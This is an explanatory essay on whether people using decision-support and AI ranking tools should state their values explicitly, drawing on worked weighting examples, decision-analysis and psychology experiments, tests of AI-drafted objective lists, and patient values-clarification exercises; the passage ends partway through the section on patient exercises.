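# Stating values explicitly in decisions made with AI support

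## Why a tool that ranks options needs values from people

Decision support software helps people choose among options by calculation. A health authority may use it to find a site for a clinic, and a school district to set its schools' opening hours. Much of this software consists of optimisation tools, which search or rank options by how well they meet a stated objective within stated constraints. When several things matter, analysts often use multi-criteria decision analysis, a group of methods that score every option on several criteria, such as cost or travel time, and combine the scores using weights. Someone has to supply the criteria and weights, and these express values, meaning what matters to a person or group in a decision, whether or not they have put it into words.

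Many authors infer from this that people who use such tools should state their values explicitly, as words, rankings, rules or numbers that a machine or another person can apply. They also expect that doing so will help people deliberate better, that is, think through the reasons for and against the options before choosing. Parts of this inference are sound, and an example with small numbers helps show which.

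### Four sites for one clinic

Suppose a health authority is choosing one of four possible sites for a new clinic. An analyst scores each site from 0 to 100 on access (how easily residents can reach it) and on cost saving, with higher scores being better. The weight on access is w, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on cost saving is 1 − w. A site's total score is w × access + (1 − w) × cost saving.

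| Site | Access | Cost saving | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 54 | 60 | 66 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
| C | 40 | 85 | 67 | 62.5 | 58 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 56 | 55 | 54 |

C ranks first when w is below 3/7 (about 0.43), B when w is between 3/7 and 4/7 (about 0.57), and A when w is above 4/7. Each threshold is the value of w at which two sites tie. B has 20 more points of access than C and 15 fewer points of cost saving, so they tie when 20w = 15(1 − w), which gives w = 3/7. A has 30 more points of access than B and 40 fewer points of cost saving, so they tie when 30w = 40(1 − w), which gives w = 4/7. Moving w from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes the top-ranked site from C to B to A, even though the sites themselves stay the same.

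D never ranks first because B scores ten points higher on both criteria, so B's total is ten points higher whatever the weight. B dominates D, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The sites that no other site dominates, here A, B and C, form the efficient frontier. Moving from one of these three to another means gaining on one criterion and losing on the other.

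A weight only has meaning relative to the scale it multiplies. Suppose 100 points of cost saving stand for 2 million dollars a year. Equal weights then treat one point of access as worth 20,000 dollars a year. If the analyst changes the scale so that 100 points stand for 4 million dollars, every cost-saving score halves, and equal weights now rank A first, with 52.5 points to B's 47.5. Even with equal weights, then, the person who sets the scale decides how much money a point of access is worth.

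Constraints also reflect values. If the authority requires at least 50 points of cost saving, A drops out and B has the best access of the remaining sites. If it requires at least 70 points of access, only A is left and the weights no longer matter. If the owner of B sells to someone else, D joins the frontier because neither A nor C beats it on both criteria, but no value of w puts D first. A board that refused to go below 50 on either criterion would still pick D. Choosing to add up weighted scores is therefore already a value judgment that a large gain on one criterion can make up for a poor result on the other.

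### The argument in steps

The inference from ranking tools to explicit values runs as follows.

1. Predictions about the options do not by themselves rank them.
2. A ranking needs a standard.
3. The standard expresses someone's values.
4. So the people who use the tool should state their values.
5. Stating them will improve their deliberation.

The opening claims are much older than the software. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), Max Weber wrote that research can tell people whether their means will achieve their end, what else will follow, and what they would have to give up that they also value. The person who acts must then weigh these consequences. Research can also help people see which ultimate standards their judgments rest on and whether those standards are consistent, but Weber thought this was the most it could do for a value judgment. He added that a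 middle course between two parties is no more scientific than either extreme, and by the same reasoning a weight of 0.5 on access is no more scientific than a weight of 0.3.

Hammersley (2017), who defends most of Weber's position, reports that social scientists now widely reject his ideal of a value-neutral social science. The argument about ranking does not depend on that ideal, because even a researcher whose values shape her choice of topic cannot work out w from a table of travel times.

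Herbert Simon brought the distinction between facts and values into the study of organisations in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). As Simonsen (1994) explains in the lecture notes *Herbert A. Simon*, a decision rests on factual premises, about how things are, and value premises, about how they ought to be. Simon's example is a town planning a new street. The town cares about speed, safety, property values, construction costs and how the cost is divided among taxpayers. Engineers know how smooth and durable each kind of pavement is and what each route would cost. The decision depends both on how much weight the town gives each objective and on how far each plan would achieve them.

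Simon warned that the factual and value premises of a problem are seldom separated in advance. A police force treats the arrest of criminals partly as an end in itself and partly as a means of protecting citizens. Similarly, if the authority cares about access to a clinic only because people who live near one seek treatment earlier, the weight it gives access rests partly on a factual belief, which a study of attendance could show to be wrong. A standard still expresses values, but its weights can also reflect factual mistakes, and asking people for their values will not correct them.

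The authority can discard D, which B dominates, without agreeing on any weights, provided it accepts the two criteria and agrees that more is better on each. Simon's criterion of efficiency is similar. It selects the alternative that achieves more when two cost the same, and the cheaper one when two achieve the same. As Simonsen quotes him, the criterion "neither solves nor avoids" the problem of comparing different values, so it cannot choose among A, B and C. Even when weights are unnecessary, the choice of criteria is a judgment about what matters. If residents also care about noise, and D is the quietest site, B no longer dominates D.

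The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, restated the point for machine learning, which they treat as a technology that makes prediction cheap. A decision maker picks an action x. The payoff u(x, θ) depends on the action and on a state of the world θ that nobody knows for certain. A prediction s narrows down the likely states, and the best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

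max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

where F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states given the prediction. Textbook decision theory takes the function u as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that someone has to work it out, at a cost in time and effort, and they call this work judgment.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card transaction. In an invented case, the software estimates a 10% chance of fraud, and an approved fraud costs the bank 500 dollars, so approving has an expected loss of 50 dollars. If turning away an honest customer costs 20 dollars, refusing has an expected loss of 18 dollars and the bank should refuse. If it costs 100 dollars, refusing has an expected loss of 90 dollars and the bank should approve, even though the prediction is the same. Judgment in this sense covers questions of fact, such as how many customers leave after a refusal,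 as well as questions of value, such as how much an honest customer's embarrassment should count beyond the lost business.

Predictions alone do not rank options, because a ranking needs a standard, and the standard expresses someone's values. Values can reach the calculation by several routes, so needing a standard does not by itself mean that the tool's users should state their own values. The software may come with default weights that nobody changes. A vendor may choose the criteria and the scales. An analyst may infer weights from past behaviour. If the authority has repeatedly chosen cheap sites with poor access, a statistical fit will give a low w and carry the old priorities forward, including any that the authority would now disown. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can exercise judgment, but they also point out that people can encode it in machines. On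 their account, self-driving vehicles became possible because someone could describe in advance what the vehicle should do in each situation. They add that a programmer can build in a rule of thumb where the situation is hard to predict and the rule does well on average.

Simon noticed that decisions imply weights even when no one has thought about them. The head of a recreation department may never compare children's health with the prevention of delinquency, but if the programme concentrates on athletics for adolescent boys, that objective still has a definite weight in practice. An outsider could infer weights from the clinic decision in the same way. An authority that chooses B behaves as if w lay between 3/7 and 4/7. No weight on these two criteria would lead an authority to choose D, so one that does has either made a mistake or taken some further criterion into account.

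People also have to decide whose values should count. The user is often an employee, and Simon argued that a higher authority should normally supply the main value premise of an official's decisions. His example was a fire chief who comes to prefer parks to fire engines and turns his department into a recreation service. A planner who entered her own weights for the clinic would be doing something similar. In medicine, the user may be a doctor, while the patient lives with the result. An engineer can also code an objective that no user has stated or seen, although the economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller, and separately Rediet Abebe and colleagues, have argued that machine learning forces institutions to state their objectives openly.

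The argument that users should state their values needs a further premise about who is entitled to set the standard and why they must spell it out. Heidari and Mohseni supply one for scientific research in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026). They argue that even an AI system that predicted perfectly what people value would not settle what they ought to pursue, because people form their ends and make them legitimate through deliberation. In their comparison, someone who could forecast an election's winner with certainty could not legitimately cancel the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They accept that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests, and they would let people delegate many routine choices. But they ask people to set the standards by which they judge AI proposals, adopt proposals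 for reasons they can state, keep real authority to reject them, and override them openly.

A committee could meet all four demands without writing down a single weight, so the argument for human direction does not yet justify expressing values as numbers. The reasons Heidari and Mohseni give concern authority and the ability to check the machine, so they would hold even if stating values did nothing to improve anyone's thinking.

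Whether stating values explicitly improves thinking is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the comparison. A board that writes down weights for access and cost saving will probably discuss the trade-off more than a board that gets a bare recommendation of site B. The harder comparison is with a board that discusses the same table of scores without writing down any weights. Writing down weights could help by reminding members of a criterion they had forgotten. It could also do harm if members concentrate on whatever is easy to score, or if the weights are constructed preferences, formed on the spot in answer to the analyst's question and dependent on how the analyst put it.

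### Before the tool runs, in rounds, or afterwards

Explicit specification can happen at three different times, and the arguments for and against it change with the timing.

People can specify their values before the tool runs. The authority agrees on w = 0.55, the software returns B, and the authority accepts that result. This prevents a board member who owns land beside site A from seeing the scores first and then claiming that access matters most to him. It is also the only practical approach when a rule must treat thousands of cases the same way. But the board may never learn that a weight of 0.58 would have given a different site. Simonsen quotes Simon, who doubted that people can specify their values well in advance, partly because they have to imagine future consequences they haven't experienced and so anticipate their own values imperfectly. Some philosophers go further and doubt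 that the values exist before the choice.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* also models the effort that judgment takes. To make a complete plan in advance, people have to make a judgment about every situation that might arise, including the many that never will. Parties to a contract face the same difficulty, and they sensibly leave out contingencies too unlikely to be worth thinking about. Better prediction helps because it lets people spend their effort on the situations they can expect to meet.

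The second way to specify values is in rounds, which is known as interactive optimisation. The board begins with w = 0.6 and the software returns A. Members decide that they cannot defend A's cost saving of 30 to the finance ministry, so they add a minimum saving of 50, and the software returns B. An observer would find it hard to tell whether the minimum was part of what mattered to them all along or whether they arrived at it on seeing the result. Planners of school timetables have worked in this way because there are far too many possible schedules to inspect one by one. The weakness is that the solutions people see first can influence what they ask for next.

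The third possibility is for the board to make its value judgement after seeing the efficient frontier. The analyst removes D, shows the board A, B and C with their scores, and lets it choose. Nobody has to name a weight, because the board can consider directly whether 30 more points of access are worth giving up 40 points of cost saving. This comes close to the division of labour that Weber described, in which researchers set out what each course of action would sacrifice and the responsible person weighs it. The board must still choose the criteria beforehand, since there is no frontier without them. The method also suits small problems best. As the number of criteria grows, one option rarely beats another on all of them, so the frontier can contain hundreds of options, which is little help to a board that has to pick one.

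A proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller fits these later stages. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that tools should give evidence for and against the options people raise, and explain the trade-offs between them, instead of making recommendations. He intends this for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options.

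### What would count as better deliberation

To show that stating values improves deliberation, researchers need something to measure. Miller offers six criteria for a good tool: it should help people identify options, foresee possible outcomes, judge how likely they are, see their effects on the people concerned, make trade-offs, and understand how the tool works and when it fails. These criteria describe the help a tool gives. Testing whether people then deliberate or decide better requires separate measures, for which there are at least six candidates.

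The simplest measure is the number of criteria people consider. It is easy to count, and someone who overlooks a criterion such as travel time will probably make a worse choice. But a long list can include trivial items, and a board may list twelve criteria and then base its decision on only one.

Values congruence is agreement between the option people choose and the values they have stated. If the authority states w = 0.6 and chooses A, congruence is perfect. Because the measure compares choices with stated values, it cannot show whether people considered those values well. It also favours explicit specification when compared with other approaches, because people who have just written down a weight have a reason to choose in line with it.

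Later satisfaction depends on luck, though not on the statement of values. If a bus company closes the route to site A, residents will be unhappy with a decision that was sensible when the board made it. They also experience only the site they got.

Agreement with experts is a reasonable test for questions of fact, such as how many patients will come to each site. Using it to judge the whole ranking assumes that the experts' weights are right. Health economists who prefer C and residents who prefer A may agree on every score in the table and differ only in how they weight the scores.

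A decision is legitimate if the people who have to live with it have good reason to accept it, given who made it and how. The election in Heidari and Mohseni's comparison shows how legitimacy differs from accuracy. A vote has authority even when the voters choose badly, but a perfect forecast of their choice has none.

The ability to give reasons is the measure closest to the meaning of deliberation, and Heidari and Mohseni favour something like it on practical grounds. They note that no one can observe whether a scientist really chose a hypothesis that an AI system had ranked first, so they would have a named person answer for the choice and defend it. But fluent reasons are easy to produce. Each site on the frontier comes first under some weight, so a competent advocate can justify A, B or C after the fact.

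The measures can disagree because one compares the decision with a prior statement, another with later experience, another with an outside opinion, and another with a procedure. Suppose the board states a weight of w = 0.6 on access in advance, then sees that choosing A would mean giving up 40 points of cost saving for 30 points of access, and chooses B. Its values congruence is poor because the choice departs from the stated weight. But its ability to give reasons has improved because members can now say exactly what they gave up and why. If the researcher asks for the weight again after the decision and the board answers 0.5, congruence becomes perfect, even though the discussion and the choice are the same.

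Experiments with AI advice show a similar divergence. Miller describes work by Buçinca and colleagues, who tried several ways of making people think before accepting a machine's recommendation, such as having them give their own decision first. Participants became slightly less likely to follow the machine when it was wrong, but the difference in their task performance was not statistically significant, and they liked these versions of the tool least.

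## Experiments on listing objectives and giving reasons

A board that forgets to list noise as a criterion will discard site D, however quiet it is. Decision analysts have found that people very often forget objectives that matter to them, which is a reason to help people state their values more fully. But psychologists have found that people who put their reasons for liking something into words sometimes make choices they are less happy with later. The two findings seem to conflict, but the experiments gave people different tasks.

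### How many objectives people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied business students facing decisions that mattered to them. An objective is something a person wants to achieve by deciding, such as a good salary, and it serves as a criterion for comparing the options. The students first wrote down every objective that was relevant to them. They then ticked the ones that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 possible objectives, and matched what they had written to what they had ticked. The researchers counted any ticked objective without a match as one the student had left out. Finally, the students ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

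| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, the average student had left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked. The MBA students had already chosen their programme, so they had recently had reason to think about it. The internship students were still choosing, and they did no better even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

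The objectives they left out were often important. Among the full-time students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had missed the top one. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they would have found it harder to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had missed their top objective. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average importance rating of 7.4 to objectives they had thought of themselves and 6.8 to those they had only recognised on the list.

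Keeney had found something similar at Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them correct a written list afterwards. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that it described the company's aims. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. Some of that gap may reflect a division of labour, since a finance director has little reason to bring up product standards.

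Some of the students may have started to care about an objective only when they read it on the list, since it is easy to tick a plausible item. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. They also added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9, which shows that the students were paying attention. But the students had never ticked that item, so its low score doesn't show whether they cared about the ticked ones before seeing them. The exact share also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list. The internship list included enhancing one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers as separate entries, which many people would treat as one objective. However, the students were generous in matching their own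 items to the list, which made their lists look more complete than they were.

The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody measured the decisions. The researchers say they have no direct evidence that people who leave out objectives choose worse. A student who forgot "allows me to meet interesting people" may have taken the same internship anyway if the same firm was best on that objective too.

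### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney followed up in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), looking for the causes of these omissions and for remedies. They first asked 94 students what mattered to them in choosing a poster for their room, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had concentrated on too few aspects of the choice, and 36% said they had not thought hard enough.

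The researchers also sorted each master list from their earlier data into four categories. In one study, students had written on average 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. An even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. The researchers concluded that people get stuck in one part of the problem. However, some of this unevenness would appear by chance, because they identified each student's fullest and emptiest categories after counting.

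One remedy was to supply category headings. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic wrote an average of 7.25 objectives unaided, then another 4.5 under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". The second attempt could have helped by itself, so the next experiment gave 158 MBA students only one attempt. Those with headings wrote an average of 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those with blank lines. But when they saw the master list, both groups found they had missed an average of 7.9. Apparently the headings led students to divide the same concerns more finely.

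A third group in that experiment saw four sample objectives, such as school reputation, to get them started. They missed an average of 10.8 objectives. Memory researchers know this effect from word lists, where seeing some of the items can make it harder to recall the rest.

In the last experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to add more. The initial lists averaged 6.39 objectives.

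| Prompt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Research shows people usually miss more than half; add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same message; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same message; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same message; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same message, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

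A polite request to check the list had almost no effect. Most of the improvement came from telling people that their list was probably incomplete, and setting a higher target helped somewhat more. Adding the headings to the message made no statistically significant difference (2.77 against 3.56). The students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), but they had read in the message that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list, so they may have been repeating that.

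Before using a ranking tool, a board can, with fairly little effort, ask members to list their own objectives without seeing examples. It can then tell them that their lists probably miss about half of their objectives and ask them to try again. Only after that do members compare lists or look at a template. Bond and colleagues recommend roughly this order for groups, because members who hear other people's ideas too early may stop looking for their own.

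### Lists drafted by generative AI

*ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), by the decision analysts Jay Simon and Johannes Ulrich Siebert, tested whether generative AI can write a good set of objectives for an organisation or a policy. Its benchmarks were six sets that experts had published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, on the evacuation of large buildings, the appraisal of junior soldiers, military energy, cybersecurity, automated driving and early drug development. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since overtaken, wrote two sets for each subject.

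One set came from a simple prompt that named the decision in a sentence and said to begin each objective with "maximize" or "minimize". The other came from a detailed prompt that also explained nine properties of a good set of objectives and asked for fundamental objectives instead of means objectives. A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective matters because it helps to achieve something else. For example, access to the clinic would be a means objective if the authority valued it only because it led to earlier treatment.

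The two researchers scored all 12 sets from 1 to 7 on each property, and at least one author of each benchmark paper reviewed the scores.

| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone concerned can follow the objectives | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | Analysts can obtain the information they need | 5 |
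| Essential | The comparison needs every objective in the set | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can assess each objective separately from the rest | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

Most of the objectives were sensible individually, but they made poor sets. Eleven of the 12 lists ran to 20 items. The lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. Those for automated driving left out speed and comfort but included minimising response time, which is a means of preventing accidents. The detailed prompt hardly helped. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. The model also kept producing means objectives despite being instructed not to.

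Redundant criteria distort a ranking once someone weights them. Suppose an AI system adds "minimise travel time" to the clinic's two criteria, and each site scores the same on travel time as on access. If the board weights all three equally, it puts two thirds of the weight on access without having decided to. Site A then wins by 70 points to 63, although site B won when the two original criteria had equal weights.

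Keeney, who wrote the benchmark paper on evacuation, reviewed the two lists for that problem and judged both "better than most individuals could create", which fits what he and his colleagues had found about unaided people. But he would not use either in a serious analysis, because only fundamental objectives should be used to compare options.

Simon and Siebert then tried two further prompting strategies on the cybersecurity and drug development problems. In one, the prompt included techniques for finding objectives, such as imagining an ideal option. In the other, an expert criticised the first draft and asked for a revision, without supplying the answer. Each strategy alone helped a little. Combining them cut each list to six objectives and raised the nonredundancy score from 2 to 5 on cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 on drug development. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 on cybersecurity but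 fell from 5 to 4.5 on drug development. The criticism also required someone who knew what was wrong with the draft, so a layperson could not easily repeat the procedure.

A worked example on military energy gives an idea of the repairs. The researchers invented a rough human list, merged it with an AI list and asked the model to improve the wording of the nine objectives that remained. An analyst then had to:

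- combine continuity of operations and protection against attack into a single objective about vulnerability;
- replace value for money with net economic impact, because the other objectives already covered the benefits that are not financial;
- turn minimising energy use into maximising mission capability;
- delete operational readiness, which is a means to mission capability;
- delete the weight and complexity of equipment, which other objectives already covered.

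Six objectives remained. The researchers noted that senior officials might still regard low vulnerability as merely a means to mission capability and the safety of personnel. Whether an objective is a means or an end depends on who is deciding, and an AI model cannot look that up.

Simon and Siebert advise people to brainstorm before they consult the AI system, so that its list does not anchor them. The experiment with sample objectives supports that advice and suggests a risk in asking the system first, although Simon and Siebert scored lists and did not observe people making decisions with them. Newer models may well write better sets of objectives, but they would still depend on what the people concerned have told them about their priorities.

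### Jams, courses and posters

In all this work the researchers assumed that people benefit from having more of their objectives in view. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked whether people who examine their preferences end up with better ones. In their first study, 49 college students tasted five brands of strawberry jam and rated them. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. The researchers compared the ratings with those of taste experts. The average correlation was 0.55 among students who simply rated the jams and 0.11 among those who had analysed their reasons. (A correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement about the ordering and spacing of the jams, and 0 would mean no relation.)

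The second study involved 243 students choosing college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Student evaluations of the courses served as the expert opinion. The choices of both groups that reflected agreed less with those evaluations than the control group's did. The result for the students who evaluated every attribute matters most for decision tools, because multi-criteria decision analysis also asks people to assess each option on each criterion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that these students' judgments became more moderate, so they distinguished less between good and bad courses. However, the students had no software to combine their assessments, and a weighted sum might have restored some of the differences.

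In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that preferring a jam the experts dislike is not obviously a mistake, so they examined whether people stayed happy with what they had chosen.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including two captioned photographs of cats. Twenty-two wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 wrote about their degree subject and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters. At the end, the experimenter invited each woman to take one home, which she chose in private.

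In the control group, 20 of 21 people took one of the paintings. Of the 22 who had given reasons, 14 took a painting and eight took a humorous poster. On a nine-point scale, those who had given reasons also rated the paintings about one point lower on average than the control group did, and the humorous posters about one and a half points higher.

About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter telephoned 40 of the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would sell it for. On a scale combining these answers, with an average of zero, the control group scored 0.26 and the group that had given reasons scored −0.26, a statistically significant difference. Before choosing, the two groups had given similar ratings to the posters they went on to take.

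Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people often do not know exactly why they like something, so when asked, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. A woman drawn to a Monet may find it hard to describe its effect on her, but easy to say that the subject is a haystack and that haystacks are dull. She then adjusts her opinion to fit what she has said and chooses accordingly. Over the following weeks the stated reasons fade, her usual way of responding to pictures returns, and she is left with a poster she likes less.

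The details only partly fit this account. If the women regretted their poster because giving reasons had led them to pass up a better one, the regret should be strongest among those who took a humorous poster. Those women were the least satisfied, but the 14 who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the control group, at −0.10 against 0.23. Some of them may have picked a painting that didn't suit them. The groups are too small to tell, and the women sorted themselves into them by choosing a poster.

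The account also assumes that people's first response is a good one. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which is reasonable for choosing posters but less so for a manager whose first impression of a job applicant depends on the applicant's accent. The researchers also expect analysing reasons to have a larger effect on people who know little about the subject. In an earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

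McMackin and Slovic (2000) reproduced the basic result and found a limit to it in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* They reported that people who gave reasons did worse at judging advertisements, a task that depends on an immediate response, but better at estimating a factual quantity. If that holds generally, giving reasons harms judgment only on certain kinds of question, and is unlikely to worsen a board's estimate of patient numbers.

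### When the question shapes the preference

Wilson's account takes for granted that each woman had a settled way of responding to pictures, to which she could return. Research on constructed preferences casts doubt on that for many choices. The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) offered people pairs of bets like this one:

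- Bet P gives a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar.
- Bet $ gives a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars.

Bets P and $ pay almost the same on average, 3.95 and 3.94 dollars. When asked to choose between them, people often took P, the safer bet. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people usually named a higher price for $. Of 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet of a pair. Someone who chooses P over $ but puts a higher price on $ has no consistent ranking of the two for an analyst to discover.

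The usual explanation is that people focus on different things when they set a price than when they choose. Because a price is an amount of money, they start from the 16 dollars they could win and adjust too little for the low chance of winning it. In a choice, they give more weight to the near certainty of winning. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences in this way.

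An analyst who elicits weights faces the same difficulty. If she asks the clinic board how many dollars a point of access is worth, members may think mainly about money, but if she asks them to choose between A and B, they may think mainly about the residents who would have to travel. The two procedures can give different values of w, and she cannot tell from the answers alone which value is the board's real weight, or whether it has one. A sensible precaution is to ask both ways and show the board any disagreement.

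This also affects how to interpret the studies of missing objectives. When a student ticks "helps me make good networking contacts", the list may have reminded her of something she already wanted, or it may have given her a reason to want it. Calling the item an omission assumes that she already wanted it.

### The separate claim about unconscious thought

The findings of the jam and poster studies are easy to confuse with a bolder claim, that people make better complicated decisions if they stop thinking about them. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued for this claim in *Science* in 2006. Their participants read about several cars, then spent four minutes either thinking about them or solving anagrams. When each car was described by 12 attributes, those who had solved anagrams picked the best car more often. The researchers inferred that these participants had kept weighing the attributes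 unconsciously.

Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested that claim in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), which combines a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a replication on 399 people. The replication used the conditions that supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distraction. In the meta-analysis, only studies with small samples found an advantage. The researchers concluded that there was no reliable evidence that a period of distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

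Wilson's explanation does not depend on unconscious weighing. The women in the control group wrote about something else before rating the posters, but on his account they simply kept their initial impression of the pictures. Nieuwenstein's results therefore do not undermine the jam and poster findings, though they remove a popular reason for advising people not to deliberate at all. The poster study also had a small sample, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on its exact numbers.

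### Listing objectives and justifying a liking

Both lines of research used posters, which makes their tasks easier to compare. Bond and colleagues asked students what they wanted from a poster before showing them any. The possible answers included "matches room décor" and "lifts my mood", and a student could give the second without knowing how a poster would do that. Wilson and colleagues showed people five posters and asked what they liked or disliked about each. To answer, people had to explain their own reactions, and such explanations are often wrong.

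People who list their objectives mostly err by leaving things out, which a second attempt or a colleague's list can correct. People who explain why they like something tend to give too much weight to whatever they can describe, and asking them for more reasons could make this worse. A list can also include a criterion that its writer can't explain. For example, a patient may list "a doctor I feel comfortable with" and judge it by meeting the doctor, without having to say what makes them comfortable.

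A ranking tool combines listing objectives with giving reasons. The board lists its criteria and scores every site on each of them, so a member who likes site B for reasons she cannot name has to find a criterion that captures her preference or give it up. This helps with travel times and costs, because those scores come from measurement. With the feel of a neighbourhood, it could leave people less satisfied with their choice, as happened with the posters. A direct test would have some people list objectives, others give reasons and others do neither before they all choose from the same set of posters. A month later, it would ask them whether their poster was still on the wall.

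## Trials of values exercises for patients

Medical researchers have run many similar experiments in which people choose between treatments instead of posters. They give one group information about its options and an exercise about what matters to each person, and give another group only the information. They then compare what the two groups choose and how they feel about their choices. These trials are the largest body of randomised evidence on whether stating values helps.

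The information usually comes in a patient decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options for one health decision, with the likely benefits and harms of each. Doctors use these aids when the best option depends on what the patient cares about, as with many knee replacements. An aid can help patients think about their values implicitly, by describing what life would be like after each treatment and encouraging them to consider it. An explicit values exercise asks them to do something, such as fill in a worksheet, move sliders on a screen or talk through their priorities with someone. IPDAS, the collaboration that sets international standards for decision aids, describes several ways these exercises might work. For example, rating or trading off the features of the options may show patients what compromise they are making, and seeing what other people valued lets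 them consider whether they are similar to those people.

### From ratings to a match

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, describe 13 kinds of exercise. The main ones differ in what they make the patient do.

| Exercise | What the patient does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists advantages and disadvantages of each option, or marks how much each one matters | Nothing adds them up |
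| Rating | Gives each outcome an importance, for example from 0 to 10 | A patient can rate everything 10 |
| Ranking | Puts the outcomes in order of importance | The order does not show how far apart they are |
| Allocating points | Divides a fixed number of points among the outcomes | More for one outcome means less for another |
| Conjoint analysis | Compares imaginary treatments that combine good and bad features | Software infers the weights, so the patient never states one |
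| Multi-criteria decision analysis | Says how much each outcome matters | Software calculates how well each treatment fits the answers |

Some exercises are guided conversations. Others derive weights by having patients compare criteria two at a time, a method called the analytic hierarchy process.

In an invented example, a woman with knee arthritis is choosing between an operation and an exercise programme with painkillers. The decision aid scores both treatments from 0 to 100 on three outcomes, and she rates the importance of each outcome from 0 to 10. Her ratings add up to 20, so the software divides each one by 20 to get a weight.

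| Outcome | Her rating | Weight | Operation | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 50 |
| Avoiding serious complications | 6 | 0.3 | 40 | 90 |
| Short recovery | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 90 |
| Match | | | 61 | 70 |

The screen then shows her a bar of 61 for the operation and a longer one of 70 for the exercises. Her ratings of 10 and 4 make pain relief count two and a half times as much as a short recovery, although she may have meant only that one was "very" important and the other "fairly" important. If she had been asked to divide 100 points among the outcomes, she might have given 70 to pain relief, 20 to avoiding complications and 10 to recovery. The operation would then have scored higher, by 73 to 62. If she had rated all three outcomes 10, the exercises would have scored higher, by 77 to 50.

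Many patients give top ratings to aims that can conflict. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 adults in family practices, who rated statements about care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Some ratings had very little connection with the treatment the same people preferred.

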